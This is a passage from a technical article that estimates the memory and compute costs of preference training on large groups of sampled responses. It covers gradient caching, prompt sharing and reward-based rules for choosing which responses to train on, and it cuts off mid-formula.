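During generation, the policy needs scores only for the next token of each response, so the scores for even 896 responses decoded together take less than half a gigabyte. In training, the scores for all positions are in memory at once. Wijmans, Huval and colleagues (2024) calculated in *Cut Your Losses in Large-Vocabulary Language Models* how training memory is divided for models spread over 16 GPUs with activation checkpointing. The log-probabilities over the vocabulary took 65% of the total for Llama 3 8B and 89% for Gemma 2 2B, a smaller model with twice the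 vocabulary.

The next table combines these amounts for responses that one GPU processes at the same time. The checkpointing column includes the working memory for one layer.

| Responses processed together | Activations, all stored | Activations, with checkpointing | Output scores, two copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 GB | 0.4 GB | 1.0 GB |
| 8 | 20 GB | 1.7 GB | 4.1 GB |
| 32 | 80 GB | 6.7 GB | 16.4 GB |

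With everything stored, 32 responses need about 96 GB on top of the memory for the model. Checkpointing reduces this to about 23 GB, most of it for output scores. These amounts are proportional to the number of tokens, so response length matters as much as m. Two responses of 8,000 tokens each, which is not unusual for a model that reasons at length, take as much memory as 32 responses of 500 tokens.

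### Why a simple group loss needs all the responses at once

A training batch normally contains many prompts, which the GPU can process separately. With the DPO loss, it can run the forward and backward passes for one pair of responses, add the gradients to a running total, and discard the activations before starting the next pair. With this method, called *gradient accumulation*, the GPU needs room for the activations of only two responses at a time, however large the batch.

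A group loss makes this harder, because its responses share one denominator. Take the loss of Gupta and colleagues from the first section. Let p_i be the share of the group's total weight on response i, so p_i = e^{s_i} divided by the sum over all m responses, and let ρ be the combined share of the good responses. Differentiating the loss gives

$$
\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{group}}}{\partial s_i} =
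\begin{cases}
p_i - p_i/\rho & \text{for a good response,} \\
p_i & \text{for a bad one.}
\end{cases}
$$

With one good and three bad responses of equal weight, every share is 0.25. The derivative is −0.75 for the good response and 0.25 for each bad one. If one bad response instead has three times the weight of each of the others, its derivative rises to 0.5, that of the good response changes to −0.83, and those of the other two bad responses fall to 0.17. The program needs the scores of all the responses before it can compute how strongly to push any one of them up or down.

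The obvious implementation runs all m responses forward, combines their scores into one loss, and then runs backward once. Leng, Si and colleagues (2026) explain in *GroupDPO* that this keeps the whole group's activations in memory until the backward pass, so memory use grows with m. In their main preference-training experiments, the group losses they tested ran out of GPU memory when implemented this way. Their 4- and 7-billion-parameter models used groups of 16 responses, each limited to 8,192 tokens. If all 16 reached the limit, a single copy of the output scores would take 67 GB with Llama 3's vocabulary.

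The same happens on a smaller scale in ordinary DPO. According to *Tulu 3* (2024), the standard code joins the preferred and rejected responses into one forward pass, which doubles the effective batch size. The Tulu team saved memory by running the two separately. In groups, too, each response affects the others only through its score s_i, a single number, so a more memory-efficient implementation is possible.

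### Operations for training, and for the whole round

The forward pass takes two operations per parameter and token, as in generation. The backward pass takes about four, because it computes two matrix products for each one in the forward pass. The total is six. If all 32 candidates enter the loss, training for one round of the running example takes

$$
6 \times (8 \times 10^9) \times (960 \times 10^6) \approx 4.6 \times 10^{19} \text{ operations}.
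$$

The figure is 1.15 × 10¹⁹ for eight responses per prompt and 2.9 × 10¹⁸ for two. The optimizer adds almost nothing, since it performs a few operations per parameter for a whole batch, while each 500-token response takes 3,000 per parameter.

Every case requires generating and judging all 32 candidates. The following table adds the compute for both steps, with an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the judge. All figures are in units of 10¹⁹ operations.

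| Responses in the loss | Generation | Judging | Training | Total for the round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m = 32 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 4.6 | 7.7 |
| m = 8 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.15 | 4.2 |
| m = 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.29 | 3.4 |

Keeping two responses out of 32 cuts the operations for training by 94%, but it cuts the total by only about 56%. Eliminating training entirely would cut the total by no more than 60%. Most of the possible saving comes from going from 32 responses to eight, which removes 45% of the total. Going from eight to two removes a further 11 percentage points. Training on eight responses instead of two could therefore be fairly easy to justify if a method learns noticeably more from them.

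How much compute selection saves also depends on the judge. With a 0.4-billion-parameter reward model, judging adds almost nothing to the total number of operations, which falls by 69% when m goes from 32 to 2. With a 72-billion-parameter judge that explains its verdict on every pair, judging takes so many operations that the same change reduces the total by less than 1%.

These totals leave out the prompts, which matter more for training than for generation. The generation engine can process a prompt once for all 32 candidates. Ordinary training code puts a copy of the prompt in front of each response, so the model processes and stores it again every time, as *Preference Packing* (Cho, 2026) points out. With a 200-token prompt, the training step processes 40% more tokens than the table assumes, and with a 4,000-token document, it processes nine times as many.

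Long prompts are common in preference data. In Capybara, a public dataset of multi-turn conversations, Cho found that prompts averaged 721 tokens, while the longer response in each pair averaged 469 and the shorter one 331. Ordinary code processes each prompt twice, once for each response, so about 64% of the training tokens are prompt tokens.

### What a reference model adds

DPO and SPPO also need the log-probability of each selected response under the reference model. This takes one forward pass, or two operations per parameter and token, and raises training compute by a third. In the running example, the totals for the round become 9.2, 4.6 and 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations for m = 32, 8 and 2. Training on two responses instead of all 32 now saves about 62% of the round's compute, slightly more than without the reference model. The group loss of Gupta and colleagues has no reference model, so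 it doesn't need this pass.

Measurements from an actual run are close to this estimate. *T2SPO* (2026) reports timings for a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning to complete tasks in WebShop, a simulated online shop. Over 360 training steps, the forward pass through the reference model averaged 20.6 seconds and the policy update 84.8 seconds. The reference model added 24% to the update time, somewhat less than a third, and took about 5% of the full 380-second step.

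The reference model's weights take another 16 GB of memory, but the model needs no gradients, optimizer state or stored activations because it never changes. Shen and colleagues free that space by keeping the weights in the computer's main memory and swapping them in for the policy's weights when needed. The Tulu team instead computed all the reference log-probabilities before training started. The loss needs only one number per response, so the results for all 1.92 million candidates would fit in 8 MB. This also frees the 16 GB, but it doesn't save any operations if each response enters the loss only once.

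### From operations to seconds

In measured runs, generating the candidates usually takes longer than training on all of them, even though training requires about three times as many operations.

In *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding*, Iso, Mitra and colleagues (2026) timed the stages of reinforcement learning on maths problems, using GRPO with two 8-billion-parameter models on 32 GPUs. One model had already learned to write long chains of reasoning, and the other was a base model without that training. Shen and colleagues had earlier timed PPO, an older reinforcement learning method, on a 70-billion-parameter model, with more open-ended prompts and a reward model to judge the responses. The table compares these runs with the one in *T2SPO*. The log-probabilities column covers extra forward passes over the finished responses, and the last column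 also includes smaller stages and other overheads.

| Run | Generation | Log-probabilities | Training | Whole step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iso and colleagues, 8B reasoning model | 133.6 s | 17.9 s | 31.4 s | 185.3 s |
| Iso and colleagues, 8B base model | 100.0 s | 17.8 s | 31.3 s | 151.2 s |
| Shen and colleagues, 70B model | 35.8 s | 4.0 s | 8.5 s | 53.7 s |
| *T2SPO*, 1.5B model | 171.7 s | 42.3 s | 84.8 s | 380.2 s |

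In the two runs by Iso and colleagues, generating responses took between five and eight times as long as recomputing their log-probabilities, although both take nearly the same number of operations. The difference comes from token-by-token decoding and the wait for the longest responses. *Online Draft Co-Training for Speculative Decoding in Large-Scale, Long-Context RL Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar division of time, with generation taking 66% to 73% of each step on a maths task and 56% on an office-assistant task in which the model also used tools.

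Selection can therefore reduce a step's duration much less than its operation count. If Iso and colleagues had dropped 94% of the responses before computing log-probabilities and training, and the time for both stages had fallen in proportion, the step would have used about 75% fewer operations but taken only 25% to 30% less time.

Preference training in long rounds, as in SPPO, may benefit more from selection, because generation runs closer to the speed its operation count implies. In that case, the proportions in the running example's table are a better guide, though still optimistic.

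### Where the memory runs out

Memory can change this picture, because the two stages reach their limits at very different batch sizes. Xu, Savani and colleagues (2025) measured the difference in *Not All Rollouts are Useful*, their paper on PODS, a method that generates many responses and trains on a selected few. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter model, on eight 80 GB A100 GPUs. The training was again reinforcement learning on maths, using the school-level word problems in GSM8K.

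As the team increased the number of responses from 8 to 512, the generation time per token fell by a factor of 21. Generating 64 times as many responses would therefore take only about three times as long if their average length stayed the same. There was no further gain beyond 512. The policy update ran out of memory with more than 32 responses per GPU. Training on more required gradient accumulation, which made the updates much slower.

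The limit of 32 applies to this combination of model, response length, hardware and software. A larger model or longer responses would lower it, and code that stores less would raise it. It limits how many responses a GPU can process in one pass, but an update can include more. GRPO calculates the advantages of all the responses in a group before training on them, so the GPU can work through a large group in pieces without needing all their activations at once.

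## Is training on every response impossible, or only expensive?

Gupta and colleagues train on a subset of the sampled responses because, they write, using all of them is "computationally infeasible". They add that naive attempts cause "memory blow-ups and diminishing returns".

Their experiments don't test these claims. In a setup close to the running example, Llama-3-8B-Instruct generated 32 responses to each UltraFeedback prompt, an 8-billion-parameter reward model scored them, and a selection rule chose which ones to train on. The preprint gives no running times or memory figures, and none of its runs trains on all 32 responses. The claims rest on citations instead. The citation for the claim that many sampled responses are near-duplicates is an odd fit, because it is to a paper about language models' bias towards particular output formats. Elsewhere in the preprint, Gupta and colleagues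 use a milder phrase, "often computationally expensive", but the abstract of the version they published at ICML 2025, a machine learning conference, still has "infeasible".

It is hard to defend the claim that training on every response is computationally impossible. Training on all 32 responses in the running example takes 4.6 × 10¹⁹ operations, or about four hours on eight H100s if they reach 40% of their peak rate. Training on eight responses per prompt would take an hour, and training on two, 15 minutes. Selection saves time, but four hours on one eight-GPU machine is an ordinary training run.

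### Training on one response at a time

Memory is a more serious obstacle, because the obvious implementation of a group loss keeps the activations of all m responses until the backward pass. The loss doesn't require this. Let p_i be a response's share of the group's total weight, and let ρ be the combined share of the good responses. Let w_i be the derivative of the loss with respect to the score s_i. It is again p_i − p_i/ρ for a good response and p_i for a bad one.

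The score s_i is the response's log-probability plus a reward term that doesn't depend on the policy's weights θ. By the chain rule, the gradient of the whole loss is therefore

$$
\nabla_\theta L = \sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x).
$$

This is a weighted sum with one term per response. Once the program knows the m weights, it can compute the terms separately:

1. Run all the responses forward without storing activations, and keep only their m scores.
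2. Compute the weights w_i from those scores.
3. Take one response, run it forward again with activations stored, multiply its log-probability by w_i as a fixed number, and run backward. Add the result to the running gradient and discard the activations.
4. After the last response, let the optimizer update the policy.

The result equals the ordinary implementation's gradient, apart from rounding, if the policy stays the same between steps 1 and 3. If training uses dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, both passes must also switch off the same parts. Since the log-probability of a 500-token response can easily be −300, the program should subtract the largest score from every score before exponentiating. Otherwise every e^{s_i} would round to zero in 32-bit arithmetic.

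The extra forward pass in step 1 raises training compute from six operations per parameter per token to eight. Activation checkpointing adds about the same amount, because it also repeats the forward pass. The table compares the memory each option needs for 32 responses of 500 tokens, counting activations and output scores but not the model itself.

| Implementation | Memory for responses | Operations per parameter and token |
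|---|---|---|
| All 32 together, activations stored | 96 GB | 6 |
| All 32 together, with checkpointing | 23 GB | 8 |
| One at a time, activations stored | 3 GB | 8 |
| One at a time, with checkpointing | 0.7 GB | 10 |

A team that already uses checkpointing to fit the group into memory could switch to the third option and use about an eighth of the memory for the same number of operations. More importantly, memory use in the last two rows doesn't grow with m, so the same GPU could handle 320 responses.

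Operation counts leave out some of the slowdown. GPUs that split a model between them must exchange weights on every pass, so many small passes require many exchanges. Xu and colleagues give this communication as one reason gradient accumulation slowed their updates. Processing four or eight short responses at a time would reduce the overhead and still use far less memory than processing the full group at once.

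SPPO and GRPO don't need the scoring pass. Plain gradient accumulation works for both, because a response's gradient doesn't depend on the current log-probabilities of the other responses.

### An example with five scores

Suppose a prompt has two good responses and three bad ones. Only differences between scores matter, so let the highest be 0. The table gives each response's weight in the full group loss. The last column shows the result of splitting the group into the first two rows and the last three, then computing a separate loss for each.

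| Response | Score | Weight in the full group | Weight after cutting the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good 1 | 0 | −0.3017 | −0.2689 |
| Bad 1 | −1 | 0.2131 | 0.2689 |
| Good 2 | −2 | −0.0408 | −0.6228 |
| Bad 2 | −1.5 | 0.1292 | 0.6219 |
| Bad 3 | −8 | 0.0002 | 0.0009 |

The update raises a response's probability if its weight is negative and lowers it if its weight is positive. Splitting the group into pieces changes these weights a lot. Good 2 gets about 15 times its proper weight because its piece no longer contains Good 1, which is more probable. Plain gradient accumulation therefore fails for a group loss, and the program has to score the whole group first.

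Training on Bad 3, in the last row, is wasteful in a different way. Its forward and backward pass takes as many operations as that of any other response of the same length, but its weight is about 200 times smaller than the next smallest. Its log-probability may have a larger gradient because its tokens are less probable, but the gradient would have to be far larger to make up for the small weight. After the scoring pass, a program could skip such responses with almost no effect on the update. If eight of 32 responses carried nearly all the weight, scoring all 32 and training on those eight would take 42% fewer operations than ordinary training on the full group.

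How often this happens depends on the scale of the scores. A gap of 8 over 500 tokens is an average difference of only 0.016 per token in log-probability. The formula Gupta and colleagues print adds up the log-probabilities of all tokens, so a few responses would probably take most of the weight in each group. Their experiments may have used a different scale, since they report tuning two parameters, β and γ, that don't appear in the formula. Dividing each response's log-probability by its length would shrink the gap to 0.016, and then all five responses would matter.

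A program can also skip work without using the weights. *Stochastic Pruning of the DPO Computation Graph* (2026) describes randomly skipping parts of a DPO step, such as the backward pass for one of the two responses. This made training up to 1.4 times as fast and lowered peak memory. Mean accuracy fell slightly, and results rose on some open-ended benchmarks and fell on others. Unlike the two-pass method, this one changes the gradient, so it involves a trade-off between speed and quality.

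### Gradient caching in practice

The two-pass method is a simple form of *gradient caching*, which Gao, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Scaling Deep Contrastive Learning Batch Size under Memory Limited Setup* (2021). They trained a search model to give a question and a passage containing its answer similar vectors. The loss compares each question with every passage in the batch, so each example's gradient depends on the rest of the batch, as it does with a group loss. Their program computes all the vectors without storing activations, saves the gradient of the loss with respect to each vector, and then reruns the model on small pieces of the batch. For a group loss, it would need to save only one number per response.

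Gao and colleagues tested this on a single RTX 2080 Ti, a consumer GPU with room for only eight questions at a time. They measured how often the correct answer appeared in the top five passages:

| Training method | Questions per update | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Small batches | 8 | 59.3% |
| Plain gradient accumulation | 128, in pieces of 8 | 64.3% |
| Gradient caching | 128 | 68.6% |

Accumulation and caching used the same number of questions per update, but accumulation compared each question against fewer wrong passages. Caching took about 20% longer than accumulation, less than the one-third increase expected from operation counts. The whole run took 31 hours. The original model needed about a day on eight professional GPUs and scored slightly lower on the measures reported for both. Checkpointing was a worse substitute because it ran out of memory above 64 examples per update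 and took twice as long as accumulation.

The 20% may not carry over to an 8-billion-parameter policy, since these models were much smaller, but the mathematics still applies. The problem was also well known by 2021. *Combined Scaling for Zero-shot Transfer Learning* (2021) reports that plain accumulation doesn't work for a loss that matches images with captions, and describes a modified version. Gradient caching remains in use, for example in *AFMRL* (2026), on a model that processes text and images for online shopping.

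### Why training on all pairs looks so expensive

A team with a working DPO program might use all 32 responses by turning them into pairs. The responses form 496 pairs, and ordinary code processes both responses in every pair, so each response goes forward and backward through the model 31 times. In the running example, training would take more than five days on the eight H100s instead of four hours. Some people may well have this in mind when they call training on every response infeasible.

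Nearly all of this work is repetition. Let Δ_i be the change in response i's log-probability relative to the reference model, as in the DPO loss. Adding up the losses for all pairs and differentiating gives

$$
w_i = \beta \sum_{j \text{ better than } i} \sigma\big(\beta(\Delta_i - \Delta_j)\big) \; - \; \beta \sum_{j \text{ worse than } i} \sigma\big(\beta(\Delta_j - \Delta_i)\big).
$$

Each weight again depends only on the 32 numbers Δ_1 to Δ_32. The program can calculate all 496 comparisons from those numbers in far less than a millisecond and then train on each response once. This requires only 32 forward and backward passes, plus 32 scoring passes if the group doesn't fit into memory. With the scoring passes, the running example takes about five and a half hours.

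The saving requires all pairs for a prompt to be in the same update. If a program shuffles the 496 pairs into different batches, the policy changes between them and the old scores no longer apply. The shuffled version also makes many more updates from the same data, so its results could be better or worse.

### Very long responses

Training on one response at a time doesn't help if a single response is very long. The output scores for 16,000 tokens still take 8.2 GB per copy.

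The program can avoid this by working through the positions in chunks. *Entropy Regularization* (2026) describes a version that uses 512 positions per chunk, discards each chunk's output scores after the forward pass, and recomputes them during the backward pass. With Llama 3's vocabulary, one copy of the scores for 512 positions takes 0.26 GB, however long the response is. The result is numerically identical, and the recomputation takes negligible time compared with running the rest of the model.

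*Efficient Knowledge Distillation for LLMs* (2026) reports memory measurements for a related loss, which trains one model to imitate another's output probabilities. On one H200 GPU with 8,000-token sequences, peak memory was 78 GB with the ordinary loss, 62 GB with the forward computation chunked, and 58 GB with both directions chunked. The last version could train on sequences about four times as long on the same GPU. It wasn't the fastest at 8,000 tokens, because its backward pass recalculates the output scores.

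*torchtune* (2026), a paper on a PyTorch training library, similarly reports that chunking reliably lowers peak memory but usually isn't the main source of speed. Memory-saving methods also don't always combine. One of the library's memory-saving options assumes one optimizer update per backward pass, which rules out gradient accumulation and therefore the one-response-at-a-time method.

### Processing the prompt only once

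Ordinary training code also processes the prompt again for every response. *Periodic Asynchrony* (2025) avoids this by joining the prompt and several responses into one sequence. A mask lets each response attend to the prompt and its own earlier tokens, but not to the other responses. According to a derivation in *Prefix Grouper* (2025), sharing the prompt this way gives the same gradients as repeating it.

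A single long sequence needs memory for all of its responses at once. *PrefixFlow* (2026) instead runs the prompt forward once, trains on the responses in separate pieces, and then runs the prompt backward once. This is harder than reusing a prompt during generation. The prompt's keys and values affect the probability of every response, so the program has to add up their gradients from all the responses.

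The saving from sharing the prompt depends on the prompt's length. With a 200-token prompt and 32 responses of 500 tokens, sharing reduces the tokens the model processes by 28%. With a 4,000-token document as the prompt, it reduces them by 86%, from 144,000 to 20,000. *PrefixFlow* examines question answering over fixed documents, videos and charts, where the prompt's median share of each sequence ranged from 75.8% to 98.0%. At those shares, a group of 32 responses would need between four and twenty times fewer tokens.

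Sharing the prompt also reduces the compute needed to train on more responses. With the 4,000-token document, training on 32 responses instead of two means processing 16 times as many tokens with ordinary code, but only four times as many with a shared prompt, because the document made up most of the tokens processed for the first two responses.

### Training on 512 responses per prompt

Some teams have already trained on much larger groups of responses, in reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) used 512 responses per prompt to further train a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving after 3,000 training steps with 16 responses per prompt. The further training covered maths, code, science, instruction following and reasoning puzzles, and ran on 64 H100s.

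The program discarded prompts whose responses were all right or all wrong, since these give no signal about what to change. It included all 512 responses to each remaining prompt in the loss. With 128 prompts per step, that is 65,536 responses per step, or about 12.5 million over the longest run. The running example has 1.92 million, though with a larger model.

The table compares this with continued training on 16 responses per prompt.

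| Responses per prompt | Extra training time | Maths | Code | Reasoning puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | none | 61.69 | 52.00 | 61.29 |
| 16 | 133.8 hours | 62.02 | 52.74 | 61.45 |
| 512 | 122.8 hours | 62.85 | 53.48 | 62.82 |
| 512 | 173.8 hours | 63.03 | 54.20 | 63.09 |

The larger groups gave better scores in less time, partly because larger batches made better use of the GPUs and nearly doubled generation speed, from 36.5 to 72.4 responses per second. The program also discarded fewer responses because 62% were usable, compared with 41% for groups of 16.

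Liu and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for using large groups. In a simplified model of one update, the direct effect of raising the probability of sampled correct tokens and lowering that of sampled incorrect ones is always to increase the total probability of correct tokens. The update also has a side effect on unsampled tokens, which can raise or lower that total. The side effect shrinks as N grows, because fewer tokens remain unsampled. A token with a probability of 1% has an 85% chance of being missed in 16 samples, but only a 0.6% chance of being missed in 512.

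However, at equal training time, the advantage of the larger groups averaged only a third of a percentage point over more than 10,000 test problems. The difference was statistically significant, but the runs with 512 responses per prompt also used a higher learning rate and trained on eight times as many responses per step. Some of the benefit could come from the larger batch, which a team could also get by using more prompts. Liu and colleagues tested no group sizes between 16 and 512, so the results don't show where returns start to diminish.

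The experiment shows that training on hundreds of responses per prompt is possible and can use the hardware more efficiently than training on a few.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Sampling*, studied how to run GRPO with much less memory, using groups of 32 responses and models of 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. Their program generates a few responses at a time, saves the rewards until it can compute the average for the whole group, and then runs the backward pass in small pieces. In principle this allows groups of any size, but their measurements cover only generation. For the smaller model, generating one response at a time instead of all 32 together cut peak memory from 21.55 GB to 10.64 GB.

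Generating responses in small batches is slower than generating them all together. On school-level maths problems, generating a group of 32 responses four at a time took 3,250 decoding steps, which better scheduling reduced to about 1,770. Generating all 32 together could take at most 1,024 steps, the length limit. One scheduling variant took only 360 steps with the larger model, but it favoured responses that finished early, so its responses averaged 21 tokens instead of 186. Filling free slots this way can bias the training data without anyone noticing.

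### Fixed memory and fixed time

"Infeasible" is accurate for some combinations of hardware, response length and code. In the running example, each of the eight H100s has about 64 GB left after storing its share of the model. The obvious implementation, which stores all activations, needs 96 GB for a group of 32, so it doesn't fit. With checkpointing it needs 23 GB and fits without any of the other methods. Even the checkpointed version would run out of memory once responses averaged roughly 1,400 tokens, which is short for a model that reasons before answering. The GroupDPO experiments, with 16 responses of up to 8,192 tokens, were well past that limit. The limit comes from the implementation, and computing the weights first removes it.

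Limited time is harder to work around. With an 8-billion-parameter reward model, a round that trains on all 32 responses one at a time takes about 2.7 times as many operations as a round that trains on only the best and worst. With a 0.4-billion-parameter reward model, the ratio is about four. A team with a fixed number of GPU-hours can therefore either train on every response or train on a selected few and use the time saved for more rounds or more prompts.

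That choice depends on how much the policy learns from the extra responses. BroRL's results suggest that large groups of responses can still help on problems with checkable answers. Gupta and colleagues didn't compare training on all 32 responses with training on a subset using the same total compute, which would be the useful comparison for open-ended prompts.

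## Which responses should be kept when selecting by reward alone?

A team that trains on only some of its sampled responses needs a rule for choosing them. Reward is the obvious basis, because the judging step has already scored every response and sorting the scores takes almost no compute. But two rules that use the same scores can keep very different responses.

### Six rules applied to ten candidates

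Suppose the policy answers one prompt ten times, and a reward model gives these invented scores on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Candidate | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 92 | 80 | 78 | 70 | 65 | 60 | 55 | 50 | 45 | 5 |

The mean is 60 and the standard deviation is about 23. J is an outlier, perhaps a response that breaks off mid-sentence. The next table shows which responses each of six rules keeps when m = 4. Best-versus-worst always keeps two, regardless of m.

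| Rule | Responses kept |
|---|---|
| Random | Any four, with a 40% chance for each candidate |
| Top-m | A, B, C, D |
| Best-versus-worst | A, J |
| Statistical rejection sampling | Mostly high scorers, by weighted chance |
| Evenly spaced quantiles | B, D, G, I |
| Maximum variance | A, B, C, J |

Random selection gives the same update on average as generating only four responses, so the compute for the other six is wasted. Top-m gives the policy no bad example, and the largest reward gap it can learn from is 22 points. The quantile rule divides the ranking into four equal parts and takes the middle of each, which represents the group fairly but omits both A and J. Best-versus-worst and maximum variance both keep J, so their results depend heavily on whether J is a useful example of what to avoid.

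### Statistical rejection sampling

Top-m and random selection are the two ends of a scale, and Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, describe a rule that covers everything in between. Their goal was to train on responses resembling those of the ideal policy, which they define as

$$
\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.
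$$

This policy takes the starting model's probabilities and shifts them towards responses with high rewards. A small β means a large shift. Nobody can sample from the ideal policy directly, but a program can approximate it by filtering samples from the starting model:

1. Find r_max, the highest reward among the candidates not yet accepted.
2. Accept each remaining candidate with probability exp((r − r_max)/β).
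3. Repeat until m candidates have passed.

With β = 20 on the scale above, the probability of passing in the first round is 100% for A, 55% for B, 20% for F and 1% for J. As β approaches zero, only the best remaining candidate can pass, which gives top-m. With a very large β, every candidate passes and the choice is random. A smaller β therefore reflects more trust in the reward model.

Liu and colleagues trained a 770-million-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts. They sampled 64 responses per prompt, kept eight, formed pairs from them and trained with the DPO loss. They also trained on all 64, which makes this one of the few direct comparisons between a selected subset and the full set on an open-ended task. Another language model judged how often the resulting summaries beat reference summaries:

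| Responses used | Pairs per prompt | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 8, chosen at random | 4 | 68.51% |
| 8, chosen by rejection sampling | 4 | 71.86% |
| All 64, each paired once | 32 | 68.84% |
| All 64, in a knockout tournament | 63 | 71.08% |

Training on eight selected responses did at least as well as training on all 64, and the tournament result suggests why. Good responses appear in more pairs than bad ones in a knockout tournament, which also shifts the training data towards high rewards. Without that shift, increasing the number of random responses from eight to 64 barely improved results.

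The team tried β at 0, 0.05, 0.5 and 5, and 0.5 gave the highest win rate according to the reward model. Top-m (β = 0) did worse, even though the same reward model had picked the winning responses. Human raters also favoured the method. In three-way comparisons that included a model trained on existing human preference data, they chose its summaries 48% of the time, against 10% for the model trained on unfiltered samples. For dialogue, the figures were 31% and 22%. However, the model was tiny by current standards, and the work covered only one round of sampling.

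### What happens to best-versus-worst as the pool grows

Iterative DPO usually pairs the best response with the worst, typically from five candidates. A larger pool should help, since the best of 200 responses will normally be better than the best of five. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, using the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. They sampled between 5 and 200 responses to each UltraFeedback prompt, scored them with the ArmoRM reward model, and trained with DPO.

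None of the four models improved steadily with larger pools. Results for the Llama base model fluctuated, Mistral-7B-Instruct improved slightly before declining, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct got clearly worse. The next table gives Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, including a later run with 400 samples. The right-hand column shows how far below the mean the lowest of N rewards would fall on average if rewards were normally distributed.

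| Candidates per prompt | Win rate | Expected position of the lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45.23% | 1.2 standard deviations below the mean |
| 20 | 46.88% | 1.9 below |
| 60 | 42.98% | 2.3 below |
| 200 | 43.11% | 2.7 below |
| 400 | 42.01% | 3.0 below |

To find a better rule, the team generated 200 responses per prompt and marked seven positions in the reward distribution: the minimum, the maximum, the mean μ, and one and two standard deviations σ above and below the mean. At each position they took the response with the nearest reward. The seven positions give 21 possible pairs, so the team built 21 datasets and trained each of the four models on every dataset, producing 84 trained models.

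The best pair was usually μ + 2σ against μ − 2σ. Training on it raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's win rate from 23.75% to 48.18%, about three points higher than the usual rule with five samples and five points higher than the usual rule with 200.

Xiao and colleagues conclude that rejecting the response at μ − 2σ is crucial. Their run with 400 samples supports a weaker conclusion. Here the chosen response is always the highest-scored one, and only the rejected response changes:

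| Position of the rejected response | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Minimum | 42.01% |
| μ − 2σ | 49.09% |
| μ − σ | 48.27% |
| μ | 48.21% |
| μ + σ | 42.32% |
| μ + 2σ | 28.42% |

Rejected responses with rewards anywhere from the mean to two standard deviations below it worked about equally well. Scores within that range differed by less than one point, which could be chance because AlpacaEval has only 805 questions. The large losses came from using the very worst response, or one nearly as good as the chosen response, as the rejected one.

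In the running example, best-versus-worst may therefore still be safe. With 32 candidates and normally distributed rewards, the lowest score is on average 2.1 standard deviations below the mean, close to the position Xiao and colleagues recommend. But real rewards are often skewed, and a very bad response like J can appear in a pool of any size.

### The worst of five against the best of all

Xiao and colleagues also propose a simpler rule that doesn't require estimating a distribution. It selects the highest-scored of all N candidates as the preferred response and the lowest-scored of five random candidates as the rejected one. As N grows, the preferred response keeps improving while the rejected one stays about as bad. Applied to the ten candidates above, the rule always selects A as the preferred response. It rejects J half the time, I 28% of the time, and a better response otherwise.

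The paper describes the lowest-reward response of five as a stand-in for one two standard deviations below the mean (μ − 2σ). If rewards are normally distributed, that response is on average only 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, and it reaches μ − 2σ about 11% of the time. The difference shouldn't matter much, because responses from the whole range below the mean worked well.

With this rule, all four models improved as the pool grew from 5 to 200 responses, except that Llama-3-8B-Instruct declined slightly between 100 and 200. With a second reward model, Skywork, scores also rose and then levelled off.

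The gain looks smaller next to results from other teams. With 400 samples and the response at μ − 2σ as the rejected one, Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 49.1%. The paper on SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model, had already reported 48.2% for ordinary DPO on the same model with only five samples, and 53.7% for SimPO. Better selection prevents a large pool from making results worse, but here the result was less than a point above a well-tuned DPO run that used an eightieth of the samples.

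### Why the lowest-scored response can be a poor choice

Pairs of the best and worst responses produced the lowest training loss of the six datasets whose loss curves Xiao and colleagues compared, but the resulting policy was mediocre, which they attribute to overfitting. They argue that the extremes of a large pool are statistical outliers. For large N, the gap between them grows roughly as 2σ√(2 log N). The DPO term log σ(gap), where σ( ) is the logistic function, flattens out when the gap is large, so the pair then provides little further training signal.

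This argument is flawed because the reward gap in the DPO loss is different from the gap between reward-model scores. The DPO gap is β(Δ_w − Δ_l), which comes from the policy's own probabilities and starts at zero for every pair, however far apart the reward-model scores are.

A modified version of the explanation is more plausible. If the worst response has an obvious flaw, such as broken formatting, the policy can quickly learn to make that flaw less likely. The loss then falls and the gradient shrinks before the policy has learned much about the finer differences between decent answers. The loss curves are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it.

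Errors in the reward model are another possible cause. The more candidates a team samples, the more its choice depends on how the reward model behaves at the extremes. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, study this for best-of-N selection, which returns the highest-scored of N responses. Let u be a response's position in the ranking, from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest, and let Q(u) be the average true quality at that position. The expected quality of the selected response is

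$$
V(N) = \int_0^1 Q(u)\, N u^{N-1}\, du.
$$

The factor N u^(N−1) puts more weight on the top of the ranking as N grows. With 64 candidates, nearly half of all selections come from the top 1% of the distribution. Errors among the highest-ranked responses can therefore lead to poor selections even when the reward model is accurate on average.

The effect of choosing the top-scoring response from a larger pool depends on the kind of errors the reward model makes. Suppose each score is the response's true quality plus a random error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, larger pools never hurt. If very large errors are much more common than in a normal distribution, the top score depends only on error once the pool is large enough, and the selected response is no better than a random one. It can even be worse than random if the reward model is least reliable on bad responses.

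*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) gives an estimate of where the decline begins when each answer is either right or wrong. If right answers have mean score μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and wrong answers have a lower mean μ_w but a wider spread σ_w, the highest-scored wrong answer catches up with the highest-scored right one near

$$
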